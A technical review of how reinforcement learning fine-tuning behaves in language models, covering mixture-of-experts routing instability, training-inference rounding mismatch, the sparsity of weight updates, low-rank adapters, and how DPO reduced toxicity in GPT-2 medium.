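PPO and GRPO assume that a small change in the weights causes only a small change in each token's probability. That is a fair assumption for GPT-2, where each layer applies the same weights to every token. It can fail in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which uses only a fraction of its weights for each token. Rounding causes a related failure because it can make two programs compute different probabilities from the same weights. The experiments on both failures mostly used problems with checkable answers, so they are evidence about RLVR.

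### How a router chooses experts

An MoE layer replaces the single MLP of a transformer layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A router chooses a few of them for each token. It multiplies the residual stream vector $x$ by a small matrix to get one score $u_i$ per expert, keeps the $K$ experts with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } K} g_i\,E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_{j \in \text{top } K} e^{u_j}}$$

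Most of the experiments below used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. In each of its 48 layers, a router sends each token to 8 of 128 experts.

The weights $g_i$ change smoothly with $x$, but the choice of experts can change abruptly. Suppose a router keeps two experts, and experts A, B and C score 2.000, 1.001 and 1.000. The layer's output is 73 percent A and 27 percent B. If C's score rises by 0.002, C replaces B, and 27 percent of the output comes from a different network. The changed output goes into the residual stream, where it can also change which experts are chosen in later layers when their scores are close.

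### One update can reroute a token

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, ran the same answers through Qwen3-30B-A3B before and after a single gradient update and found that about 10 percent of the active experts were different. When a token is routed to different experts, PPO's ratio of new to old probability compares the outputs of two partly different networks, so it can be far from 1 even if the update was small.

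Clipping gives only partial protection because it doesn't cap the ratio when the advantage is negative. If rerouting raises a token's probability from 0.05 to 0.5 in a bad answer, GRPO pushes that token down ten times as hard as a neighbouring token whose probability stayed the same. Zheng and colleagues report that the resulting collapse was often irreversible, even when they returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the settings. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a GRPO run on a 30-billion-parameter MoE model that failed at step 10, but adds that GRPO can work on such models with a small enough learning rate and enough sampled answers.

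Alibaba's team first fixed this with routing replay, which stores the experts the old policy used for each token and makes the new policy use the same ones when the ratio is computed. GRPO didn't converge properly on this model without replay, but storing the choices takes memory and communication time.

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) avoids the need for replay by giving the whole answer one ratio, the geometric mean of its $T$ token ratios:

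$$\bar\rho = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \rho_t\Big)$$

If one token in a 1,000-token answer has a ratio of 10 and the others have a ratio of 1, the geometric mean is 1.0023, and every token gets that weight. *Rethinking GSPO* (2025) attributes GSPO's stability on MoE models to this averaging.

The averaging also requires a much narrower clipping range. Zheng and colleagues let the mean ratio fall 0.0003 below 1 or rise 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO's token ratios. The example's mean of 1.0023 is well above that range, so GSPO would drop the whole answer from the update if its advantage were positive. One rerouted token can no longer cause an enormous update, but it can still exclude a whole answer. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet it reached better results with the same amount of computing. Alibaba used it for Qwen3 and, according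 to *What Broke & Why*, for Qwen3.5.

*Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) proposes a milder remedy that leaves the router unconstrained and gives less weight to tokens whose routing has changed.

### The same weights in two engines

A large training system generates text with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, and computes the gradients with a training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron. The two programs compute different probabilities for the same text because they add numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order.

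The two engines' probabilities usually differ only slightly. But in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without experts, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found some tokens to which the inference engine gave a probability of 1 and the training engine a probability of 0. The push on a sampled token's logit is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the training engine's probability, so these tokens get the full push when they would have received none if both engines had given a probability of 1.

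If $\mu$ stands for the inference engine's probabilities, the correct weight for a sampled token is a product of two ratios:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)}}_{\text{disagreement between engines}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}}_{\text{change since sampling}}$$

Standard PPO and GRPO correct only for the policy's change since sampling. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) also multiplies each token's gradient by the disagreement ratio, up to a cap $C$. In the earlier three-token example, the generating program gave the tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while the training program gave them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The correction weights the tokens by 1.17, 0.67 and 1, so a constant reward has no effect on the logits on average, as it should. Without a cap, a token with a probability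 of 0.5 in training and 0.01 in inference would get a weight of 50. Published runs have used caps of 2 and 5, but any cap brings back some of the bias.

In theory, the weight should cover the whole answer, because the inference engine also generated the earlier tokens, but the errors for each token then multiply. If each token's log ratio varies randomly by 0.01, the log ratio of a 10,000-token answer varies by about 1, and a typical weight could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.7. Masked importance sampling limits the effect by discarding answers whose weight is above the cap.

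### Replaying the inference engine's choices

Routers increase the mismatch between the inference and training engines. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, the inference engine, then ran the same text through Megatron, the training engine. The KL divergence between the engines was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without experts. About 10 percent of routing decisions differed, and 94 percent of tokens used different experts in at least one layer. If a differing decision usually swaps only one of the eight experts chosen, switching engines changes little more than 1 percent of expert choices, far less than the 10 percent reported for a gradient update.

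Their remedy, rollout routing replay, records which experts the inference engine chose and forces the training engine to use them. This halved the KL divergence and made training about 3 percent slower. The table shows the best average score on four mathematics tests and the step at which training collapsed, if it did. No run lasted longer than 180 steps.

| Method | SFT start, 8 gradient steps per batch | SFT start, 1 step | Base start, 1 step |
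|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.8 (collapsed at 120) | 62.2 (60) | 61.7 (105) |
| GRPO with TIS | – | 66.2 (105) | 69.2 |
| GSPO | 66.8 | – | – |
| GRPO with replay | 68.1 | 71.8 | 70.7 |
| GRPO with TIS and replay | – | 70.1 | 69.2 |

GRPO with TIS collapsed when training started from the fine-tuned model but not when it started from the base model, so the architecture alone doesn't determine whether training works. But each setting was run only once, so the difference could be chance. Taking the best score from each run also makes the unstable methods look better than they are.

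*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a later study by Zheng, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba (2025), contradicts part of this. They trained a model of the same size for hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours. With one gradient step per batch, replay made the engines agree more closely but didn't improve the results, and TIS alone was the most stable method. They point out that their runs were longer than those of Ma and colleagues, and that their inference engine used 8-bit numbers, which increases the disagreement between the engines.

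Replay became essential once training took several steps per batch. Replaying the training engine's own earlier expert choices worked better with two steps, and replaying the inference engine's choices worked better with four or eight. A likely reason is that replay also introduces a bias. It improves the model as it would perform with the recorded experts, but after training the model chooses its own. The added stability outweighs this bias only when the policy changes a lot between sampling and updating.

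The Alibaba team also tested whether the earlier fine-tuning mattered. They fine-tuned three versions of a smaller MoE model, each on answers from a different teacher model, then applied the same stable reinforcement learning recipe to all three. The versions ended with similar scores. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses replay for a different purpose. Its method varies the experts during sampling to get more diverse answers, then uses replay to train with the same experts that produced each answer.

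### The dispute over float16

Most large models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. It uses 8 bits for a number's scale and 7 for its digits, while the older float16 uses 5 and 10. Float16 is therefore more precise. The next number after 1 is 1.00098 in float16 and 1.0078 in bfloat16. But float16 can't represent numbers above about 65,500, and it turns very small gradients into zeros. Developers can keep these gradients from becoming zeros by multiplying the loss by a large factor before backpropagation and dividing the gradients by it afterwards. Bfloat16 doesn't need this step, so it became the standard for pretraining.

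Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, argue that bfloat16 is the root cause of the disagreement between the training and inference engines. They collected 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20 and 80 percent of the time, so a sound algorithm should reach nearly 100 percent. In bfloat16, GRPO peaked at 73 percent in one training library and 84 percent in another, then collapsed. TIS reached 82 and 88 percent before it also collapsed. Masking whole answers kept training stable, but progress was slow and peaked at 95 percent. In float16, a plain policy gradient with importance weights reached 99 percent.

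Float16 also made runs more stable with an MoE model, with low-rank adaptation and with a model derived from Llama. Before training, the small model scored about equally well in either format, so the gain came from training rather than from more accurate inference.

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) dispute that the format is the root cause. Their runs on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model collapsed around step 300, and switching to float16 didn't prevent it. A learning rate ten times lower kept the disagreement small for much longer, which shouldn't happen if the disagreement were just fixed rounding noise. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training moves the weights into a region where the same rounding errors change the output more. They also prove that the error in the gradient can grow with the square of the answer's length. In their runs, answers grew from about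 1,000 tokens to over 3,000 around step 100. They propose starting to lower the learning rate after such a surge.

Qi and colleagues found that only masking whole answers prevented collapse in bfloat16, while Zhang and colleagues found that only token-level TIS did in their comparison. *Relax* (2026) found that float16 made the gap between the engines' log-probabilities 7.7 times smaller for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and sped up training at first, but the final rewards were nearly equal. Float16 clearly reduces this gap, but it doesn't guarantee stable training.

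### Where the rounding happens

In *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, Ke, Cai and Wang (2026) traced the failure to three parts of the network. They trained four Qwen-family models with up to 8 billion parameters in bfloat16, and all four collapsed. The inference engine kept some intermediate results in 32 bits, whereas the training engine rounded them to 16. This happened in the normalisation of the residual stream, the MLP's activation function and the rotary position embedding (RoPE), which many newer models use instead of GPT-2's learned position vectors. RoPE rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position.

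When Ke and colleagues made the training engine keep the RoPE results in 32 bits too, none of the four models collapsed. Yet this change lowered the KL divergence between the engines by only 22, 3 and 9 percent in the three models where they measured it. The average size of the disagreement is therefore a poor guide to whether training will collapse. The unrounded values in these parts of the network lie unevenly between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers, and one possible reason is that their rounding errors may add up instead of cancelling. The evidence covers only Qwen-family models trained on mathematics.

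Extra precision on one side doesn't always help. Keeping only the activation function's results in 32 bits increased the disagreement in two of the three models. In *Defeating the trainer-generator*, a small Qwen3 model couldn't learn to write shorter answers at the training library's default 32-bit precision. The most thorough remedy is to make both engines compute exactly the same numbers, as vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* demonstrates with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

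Sparse attention, used in some newer designs, adds another hard choice, because each position attends only to the earlier tokens or blocks with the highest scores. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) explains that gradients can't pass through this selection, and uses a separate loss to train the part that makes it. A near tie between two tokens could flip the selection, as it does with experts. *HyScale* (2026) breaks exact ties by position, so that two runs on the same inputs always select the same tokens, but two engines with slightly different scores could still select different ones. That is a reason to expect similar trouble in reinforcement learning, though it is an inference rather than a measured result.

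None of the runs described above used a reward model trained on human preferences. The same mechanisms should still apply to RLHF, because rerouting and rounding distort the policy's probabilities however the program scores the answers. The damage may be smaller in ordinary RLHF. Chat answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning texts in these experiments, which could reach about 30,000 tokens, and a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves.

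### Chat tokens, tied embeddings and dropout

Other features of the starting model matter particularly for RLHF with a learned reward. The arguments here are based on the gradient formulas, not on measured failures.

If a chat template's special token never occurs in pretraining, its embedding row stays essentially random. Its unembedding vector does change, because the token is a wrong prediction at every position and each update slightly lowers its logit, which ends up very low. SFT has to correct both the embedding and the unembedding vector. If developers mask the prompt, the tokens that open a turn are never prediction targets, so their embeddings are updated only by gradients that flow back through the attention heads.

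The closing token also has to be likely enough for the policy to sample it. If SFT left its probability at 1 in 100,000 where an answer should end, only about 1 in 200 batches of 512 answers would contain a correct stop for the reward to reinforce. The other answers would run on, perhaps to the length limit, and their scores would be unreliable.

An untrained end-of-text token affects the reward model too. The residual stream at that position starts with the token's embedding. The embedding's direct contribution to the score is the same for every answer, so it cancels when answers are compared. But the attention heads also use the embedding to determine how much weight each part of the answer gets, and the reward model must learn this weighting from the preference data.

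A model with tied embeddings, such as GPT-2, uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. When RLHF makes a word less likely in answers, it therefore also changes the vector the network receives when a user writes that word. Tying didn't decide the outcome in Ke and colleagues' experiments, however. Qwen3's 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models have tied embeddings and the 8-billion-parameter model doesn't, but all three collapsed and the same repair worked for each.

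Dropout sets a random share of activations to zero during training, and GPT-2's developers used a rate of 10 percent. If it stays on during PPO, two passes through identical weights give different probabilities. If dropout raises a token's log-probability by 0.2 between the passes, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1.22. That exceeds InstructGPT's limit of 1.2, so PPO would discard the token if its advantage were positive, even though the policy hadn't changed. Developers can prevent this by switching dropout off for PPO. Ma and colleagues note that modern language models typically don't use dropout, so the problem mostly affects older models.

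## How many weights move, and which ones?

RLHF could change every weight in the network. The simplest way to count the weights it does change is to compare the model's saved weights from before and after training. The share of weights that stay the same is called the update sparsity. Sparsity here refers to the update, since the trained network has as many non-zero weights as before.

### Counting the unchanged weights

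Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared weights before and after reinforcement learning in ten released models, which developers had trained with seven different methods. Reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96 percent of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. Even in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went through about 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning without any SFT, 86 percent of the weights stayed the same.

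The paper calls all seven methods reinforcement learning, but four of them, including DPO, train on a fixed set of answers. The only PPO model among the ten is Math-Shepherd, a mathematics model trained without human annotations. So the ten include several models trained on preferences but no clear case of classic RLHF.

Nearly every attention and MLP matrix had a similar share of changed weights, and only the layer normalisation weights hardly changed. The updates also had nearly full rank, averaging above 99 percent of the maximum in the four models that Mukherjee and colleagues checked. The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in which it can shift a matrix's output. A rank-1 update can only add multiples of one fixed vector to that output, while a full-rank update to a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix can shift it in all 1,024 directions.

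They then trained the starting model again, freezing every weight that had stayed the same in the first run. They did this once with DPO and once with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that scores the steps of a solution. The partly frozen models did slightly better than the fully trained ones, averaging 41.9 against 40.3 over five tests for DPO and scoring 72.2 against 69.8 on a mathematics test for PRIME. After training, 94 percent of the weights matched between the two DPO models, and 90.5 percent matched between the two PRIME models.

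The scores are better evidence than the matching weights, because a frozen weight matches automatically, having not moved in the full run either. If the PRIME run left about 77 percent of weights unchanged, as in the released PRIME model, then roughly two fifths of the trained weights ended up with different values in the two runs. All the weights matched to within 0.0001, but this is a loose test, because at the learning rate of these runs, $5 \times 10^{-7}$, a weight typically needs about 200 steps in one direction to move that far.

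Mukherjee and colleagues also looked for the reason so many weights stay unchanged. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping made almost no difference. GRPO left 69.8 percent of weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8 percent without it. The training data mattered far more. Fine-tuning a Qwen model on its own correct answers left about 91 percent of its weights unchanged, even though this is a form of SFT, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left under 8 percent unchanged. Some of these comparisons use released models, whose training also differed in other ways.

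### A tolerance that hides small changes

Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, point out that a fixed tolerance doesn't suit bfloat16, because the gaps between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers grow with the size of the numbers. The gap is 0.00012 near 0.02 but 0.0000076 near 0.0015, so a weight near 0.0015 can move to the next number and still count as unchanged.

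Zhu and colleagues instead treat two weights as equal if they differ by at most 0.1 percent of the larger one. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers always differ by at least 0.39 percent, so only identical numbers count as equal. By this test, RLVR left 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6 to 19 percent.

The measured share of unchanged weights can depend heavily on the test. For DeepScaleR, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77.4 percent of weights were unchanged under the fixed tolerance. Zhu and colleagues, using a different test, found 53.8 percent for the same model and starting point.

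An appendix to the study by Mukherjee and colleagues also supports this. They repeat the count with smaller tolerances, and the result at 0.00000001 should be close to that of an exact comparison.

| Model | Training | Unchanged, tolerance $10^{-5}$ | Unchanged, tolerance $10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | KTO, a relative of DPO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
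| Math-Shepherd 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |

The PPO model loses the most from the stricter test. Nearly half of its weights changed, not a fifth.

Even with a single tolerance, SFT and reinforcement learning overlap in the share of weights they change. Wu and colleagues list one SFT model with 60 percent of its weights unchanged and one RLVR model with 47 percent, although they started from different models. Most SFT models in all three studies still changed far more of their weights than most of the other models.

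### Why most steps leave no trace

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that nearly all the unchanged weights did receive a gradient. They trained five chat models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics with GRPO, so this is again evidence about RLVR. About 99 percent of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99 percent also had the same bfloat16 value after the step as before it.

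The optimiser updates the 32-bit master copy of each weight, and the program rounds that copy to bfloat16 before running the network. A small update changes the master copy but often leaves the rounded copy the same. Miahi and Belilovsky give a rule of thumb that a change must reach about 1/256 of the weight's size to change the rounded copy.

Under this rule, a weight of 0.02 must move by about 0.00008 before its bfloat16 value changes. Adam typically moves a weight by about the learning rate, 0.000003 in these runs, in one step, so the change takes about 26 steps in the same direction. The exact number is slightly smaller, about 20 steps, because bfloat16 numbers near 0.02 are 0.000122 apart and a weight that starts on one of them only has to move half that distance, or 0.000061, to round to the next.

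However, the steps rarely all go in the same direction. If each step went up or down at random, the weight would take about 400 steps on average to get 20 steps away from its starting point. Runs of this kind often last only a few hundred steps, and Miahi and Belilovsky used 400.

Rounding may also explain why the layer normalisation weights hardly change. These weights are often close to 1. By the same rule, a weight of 1 must move by 0.004 before its rounded value changes, which takes about 1,300 steps in one direction.

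If small steps and coarse rounding cause the sparsity, larger steps or finer rounding should remove it. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate and report that most of the sparsity disappeared. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in float32. The models performed identically, but the weight updates were no longer sparse, so sparsity can't be the reason that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT. Neither group gives figures for these tests, but the results agree.

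These results also cast doubt on Mukherjee and colleagues' inference, from comparing saved checkpoints of a PRIME run, that about 70 percent of the weights were never updated in training. The checkpoints can't show that, because the master copies of those weights may have changed without crossing a rounding boundary.

Rounding only partly explains which weights stay the same, because the master copy keeps every small update and updates in the same direction add up. Over 400 steps in one direction, a weight of 0.02 would move by 0.0012, about ten times the gap between neighboring bfloat16 values. If its bfloat16 value is the same after 400 steps, the updates must have been small or mostly cancelled out. The pattern of unchanged weights therefore partly reflects the gradients, along with the size of each weight.

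Large training systems have to send updated weights to the engine that generates text, and this effect lets them send less data. Miahi and Belilovsky send only the bfloat16 values that changed, which cuts the transfer for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to about 108 megabytes and still gives the engine exactly the same weights. With a higher learning rate, this method would reduce the transfer by less, but there is little room to raise the rate because their training became unstable above about 0.000005.

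### Do the same weights change every time?

Separate training runs from the same starting model change many of the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO twice with different random seeds, and 60.5 percent of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7 percent expected by chance. They also found that 59 percent of the weights that changed in a DPO model changed in a PRIME model trained on different data, compared with 23 percent expected by chance.

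Zhu and colleagues found a similar overlap among five RLVR models that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but were trained on different data. If two runs changed equally many weights in one layer's query matrix, the reported overlap implies that about 73 percent of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 60 percent expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along whole rows or columns of the attention matrices, which appeared early in training and stayed in place.

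To explain this, Zhu and colleagues propose three "gates" that an update passes through.

The first gate limits the size of each step. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from its own samples, so one update should change its output probabilities only a little. If a step $\Delta$ produces a KL divergence of at most $K$, then for small steps

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta \lesssim K \quad\text{and so}\quad \|\Delta\| \lesssim \sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

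where the matrix $F$ measures how quickly the output changes when the weights move, and $\mu$ is its smallest value along the directions in which the weights can move. This bound is only as good as $\mu$. Large networks probably have many directions in which the weights can move almost without affecting the output. If $\mu$ is 10,000 times smaller, the bound allows a step 100 times larger. A small SFT step also changes the output only slightly, so the bound by itself doesn't separate the two kinds of training.

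The second gate is the geometry of the pretrained weights. One can write any weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

where each part responds to one input direction $v_k$ and writes along one output direction $u_k$, with a strength $\sigma_k$. The parts with the largest strengths are the principal directions. Zhu and colleagues argue that a small change to one of these would disturb the output a lot, so reinforcement learning mostly changes the matrix in other directions.

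The third gate is bfloat16 rounding, which hides the smallest changes and so makes the pattern look like sparsity.

The paper's theorems show that a small update can only slightly rotate the principal directions or change their strengths. This is true whatever the update's direction, so the theorems don't establish the title's claim that RLVR "provably" avoids the principal directions. The claim that training favors other directions depends on the experiments.

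In the experiments, RLVR left the principal directions and their strengths almost unchanged, while SFT changed both much more. The same was true of two 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with similar mathematics scores. The team then marked the individual weights that contribute most to the principal directions. RLVR had changed fewer of these than expected by chance, and more of the smallest weights. Rounding probably explains part of this, because the marked weights tend to be large, and a large weight has to move further before its stored value changes.

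Another experiment avoids this problem by controlling which weights can change. Zhu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and froze a different set of weights in each run. The table shows the average score on four mathematics tests.

| Weights that could train | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal only | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
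| Non-principal only | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small only | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random choice | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only the principal weights gave the worst result after both 320 and 500 steps, scoring 1.6 and 1.5 points below training the same number of other weights. Training a random 74 percent of the weights did no better than training the non-principal half. These results fit the theory, but the differences are small, and the table gives only one score for each setting, with no measure of variation between runs.

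### The rotation experiment

The strongest test of the second gate changes the weights without changing what the network computes. An attention head uses its value and output matrices only as the product $W_O W_V$. If $R$ is a rotation, one can replace $W_V$ with $R\,W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O R^\top$. The rotations cancel,

$$W_O R^\top R\, W_V = W_O W_V$$

so the head's output is exactly what it was, even though nearly every number in the two matrices is different.

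Zhu and colleagues did this in two layers of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, and also shuffled the order of the heads in one of them. They then trained the model with RLVR and compared the weights that changed with those that changed in an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance in the two altered layers and stayed high in all the others.

Where the updates occur depends on the particular values that pretraining left in the weight matrices, not only on the function those values compute. This is good evidence that the starting model determines where the changes appear.

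The experiment is less informative about the reason, because its result fits both the geometric theory and a simpler account in which weight size explains much of the pattern. Shuffling the heads moves their weights to new positions, so a position-by-position comparison would find little overlap even if training changed the same heads. Rotation also mixes each weight with others in its head, which makes some small weights large and some large ones small. That alone would alter which changes survive rounding.

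Zhu and colleagues also looked at two models trained on preferences, one with DPO and one with a similar method called SimPO. Training left both models' principal directions nearly intact and mostly changed other weights, as it did in the RLVR models. The paper calls these RLHF models, but neither was trained with classic RLHF.

### Same places, different directions

Wu and colleagues seem to contradict the finding of a shared pattern. They compared two pairs of RLVR models, each pair built on the same starting model. Within each pair, the two models' updates to each layer were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity close to zero (1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions).

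Both findings can hold because overlap depends only on which weights changed, while cosine similarity also depends on the direction and size of each change. Suppose two runs change the first two of four weights, one by $(+1, +1, 0, 0)$ and the other by $(+1, -1, 0, 0)$. Their overlap is perfect, but their cosine similarity is zero. If two runs changed the same million weights in a real layer, but the signs of the changes were random, the cosine similarity would typically be only about 0.001.

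DeepScaleR appears in both studies, so the choice of models probably doesn't explain the difference. Plausibly, the starting model largely determines which weights can visibly change, while the data and the random samples determine the direction of those changes. Rounding would contribute to the starting model's influence, because every run from the same model begins with the same small weights, and changes show most easily in small weights.

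The orthogonal updates matter for model merging, in which developers average the weights of separately trained models to try to combine their abilities. Wu and colleagues merged two 7-billion-parameter SFT models, and the merged model scored higher on school mathematics problems than the two models' average score. When they merged two RLVR models with the same methods, the merged model scored below the two models' average. One reason may be that averaging leaves each of two orthogonal updates at half strength, while updates in the same direction keep their full strength.

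Two runs may therefore change the same weights in different ways. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest using the weights changed in a DPO run to decide which ones to train in a PPO run, which takes more compute. That could work, but the DPO run would only identify the weights to train, not the direction to move each one.

### Why very small adapters can be enough

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains far fewer numbers than even the sparsest of these updates changes. It freezes the original matrix $W$ and learns an addition to it,

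$$W' = W + B A$$

For a $d \times d$ matrix, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, so their product $BA$ has rank at most $r$. With $r = 1$, a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix in GPT-2 medium needs 2,048 trained numbers instead of about a million. Rank-1 adapters on all the model's attention and MLP matrices would contain about 442,000 numbers, or 0.15 percent of the 302 million in those matrices. At 16 bytes per trained weight, the adapters would take 7 megabytes of memory during training, compared with 4.8 gigabytes for training the full matrices.

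Zhu and colleagues report that John Schulman and the company Thinking Machines found, in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), that even rank-1 adapters could match full training in reinforcement learning. This is less surprising given how little information rewards can carry. A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit per answer. The InstructGPT run sampled 256,000 answers, so pass-or-fail rewards would have supplied at most 256,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter for GPT-2 medium has more than 256,000 numbers, and each can store several bits.

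SFT supplies far more information than reinforcement learning. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.25 carries two bits, so an answer of 100 such tokens carries 200. An adapter large enough for reinforcement learning may therefore be too small for SFT on a big dataset. The bit count shows only that the adapter has room for the information in the rewards, not that training will find the right values.

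A rank-1 change can produce the improvement even though full training produces updates of nearly full rank, because rank counts every direction equally, however weak it is. A full-rank update could have one strong direction that produces all the improvement and a thousand faint ones that do nothing.

Ordinary training has several ways to produce such faint directions. For any one matrix, each token position contributes a gradient of rank 1, so a batch with thousands of tokens can already reach full rank. Adam then rescales each weight's gradient separately, which breaks up any simple structure. Rounding does too. Take an update of rank 1, and suppose that rounding removes every change smaller than 1.5:

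$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second matrix has rank 2, although the only difference is that a small change has disappeared. So a sparse, full-rank update can be the rounded version of a much simpler one. To test whether this is true of real updates, one could keep only the strongest few directions of a full update and measure how much of the improvement remains.

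LoRA also partly avoids the rounding problem. In the standard method, $B$ starts at zero, so its values are small, and the values bfloat16 can represent are closer together near zero. The program doesn't have to add each tiny change to a much larger weight unless the developer merges the adapter into $W$ at the end.

Zhu and colleagues argue that small adapters work because useful updates lie outside the principal directions and change the matrix only slightly, so a small adapter can approximate them, at least in short runs. They tested this by comparing ordinary LoRA with PiSSA, a version that starts its adapter from the principal directions. The Schulman report, as they describe it, expected such variants to bring further gains. In runs of 200 steps on two small models, with ranks from 8 to 64, PiSSA was no better than ordinary LoRA, and at higher learning rates it often collapsed earlier.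 That agrees with the theory, though PiSSA could also have failed because changing the strongest parts of a matrix at a high learning rate is risky in any kind of training.

All this evidence on adapters comes from training on mathematics. There is less evidence for human feedback, but Mukherjee and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sidahmed and colleagues that used LoRA for RLHF and got competitive results with much less computing. A reward model's score can carry more than one bit of information per answer, so the limit on how much the policy can learn is looser in RLHF than with pass-or-fail rewards.

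## Which internal mechanisms change, and which are kept?

Small weight changes in many layers can add up to a large change in behaviour. To find out what these changes do, researchers run the same text through a model before and after training and compare the activations, which are the vectors and coefficients the network computes as it processes the text. The case they have worked out in most detail is GPT-2 medium trained with DPO to avoid toxic language.

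### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

Lee and colleagues first looked for how the base model represents toxicity. Using about 560,000 labelled online comments, they trained a linear probe, a single vector whose dot product with the final residual stream indicates whether a text is toxic. The probe classified 94 percent of the validation comments correctly. They then picked the 128 MLP value vectors closest in direction to the probe. To test whether these vectors affect the toxicity of the output, they subtracted a scaled copy of one of them from the residual stream in the last layer. This lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

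For the DPO data, GPT-2 generated two continuations of each Wikipedia sentence, one normally and one while the probe steered it towards toxic text. The normal continuation was automatically labelled as preferred, so the 24,576 pairs contain no human feedback. Training ended after about 6,000 pairs, when the validation loss stopped improving. The toxicity score was then 0.208, and perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower means better prediction) had risen only from 21.7 to 23.3.

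The weights barely changed. Every part of the network, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. But on the same prompts, the neurons (key-value pairs in the MLP layers) that promote toxic words fired less strongly than before, which lowered the coefficients on their value vectors.

Lee and colleagues explain this by an offset in the residual stream. They compared the stream in the two models just before the MLP part of layer 19, which contains one of the most toxic value vectors:

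$$\delta = x_{\text{DPO}} - x_{\text{base}}$$

The difference $\delta$ was similar across prompts. It changes the dot product of the stream with a neuron's key $k$ by $\delta \cdot k$. If the dot product was 2 and $\delta \cdot k$ is −3, the result is −1. GPT-2's activation function, GeLU, then returns −0.16 instead of 1.95, so the toxic vector contributes little to the sum.

The offset comes from many tiny changes in earlier layers. Most value vectors in the layers just below layer 19 moved in the direction opposite to $\delta$, but these changes push the stream along $\delta$ because their coefficients are usually negative. Most neurons are inactive on any given input, and GeLU gives an inactive neuron a small negative coefficient instead of exactly zero. If 70,000 value vectors each move by 0.001 against $\delta$ and each have a coefficient of −0.1, each adds only 0.0001 along $\delta$,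 but together they add 7.

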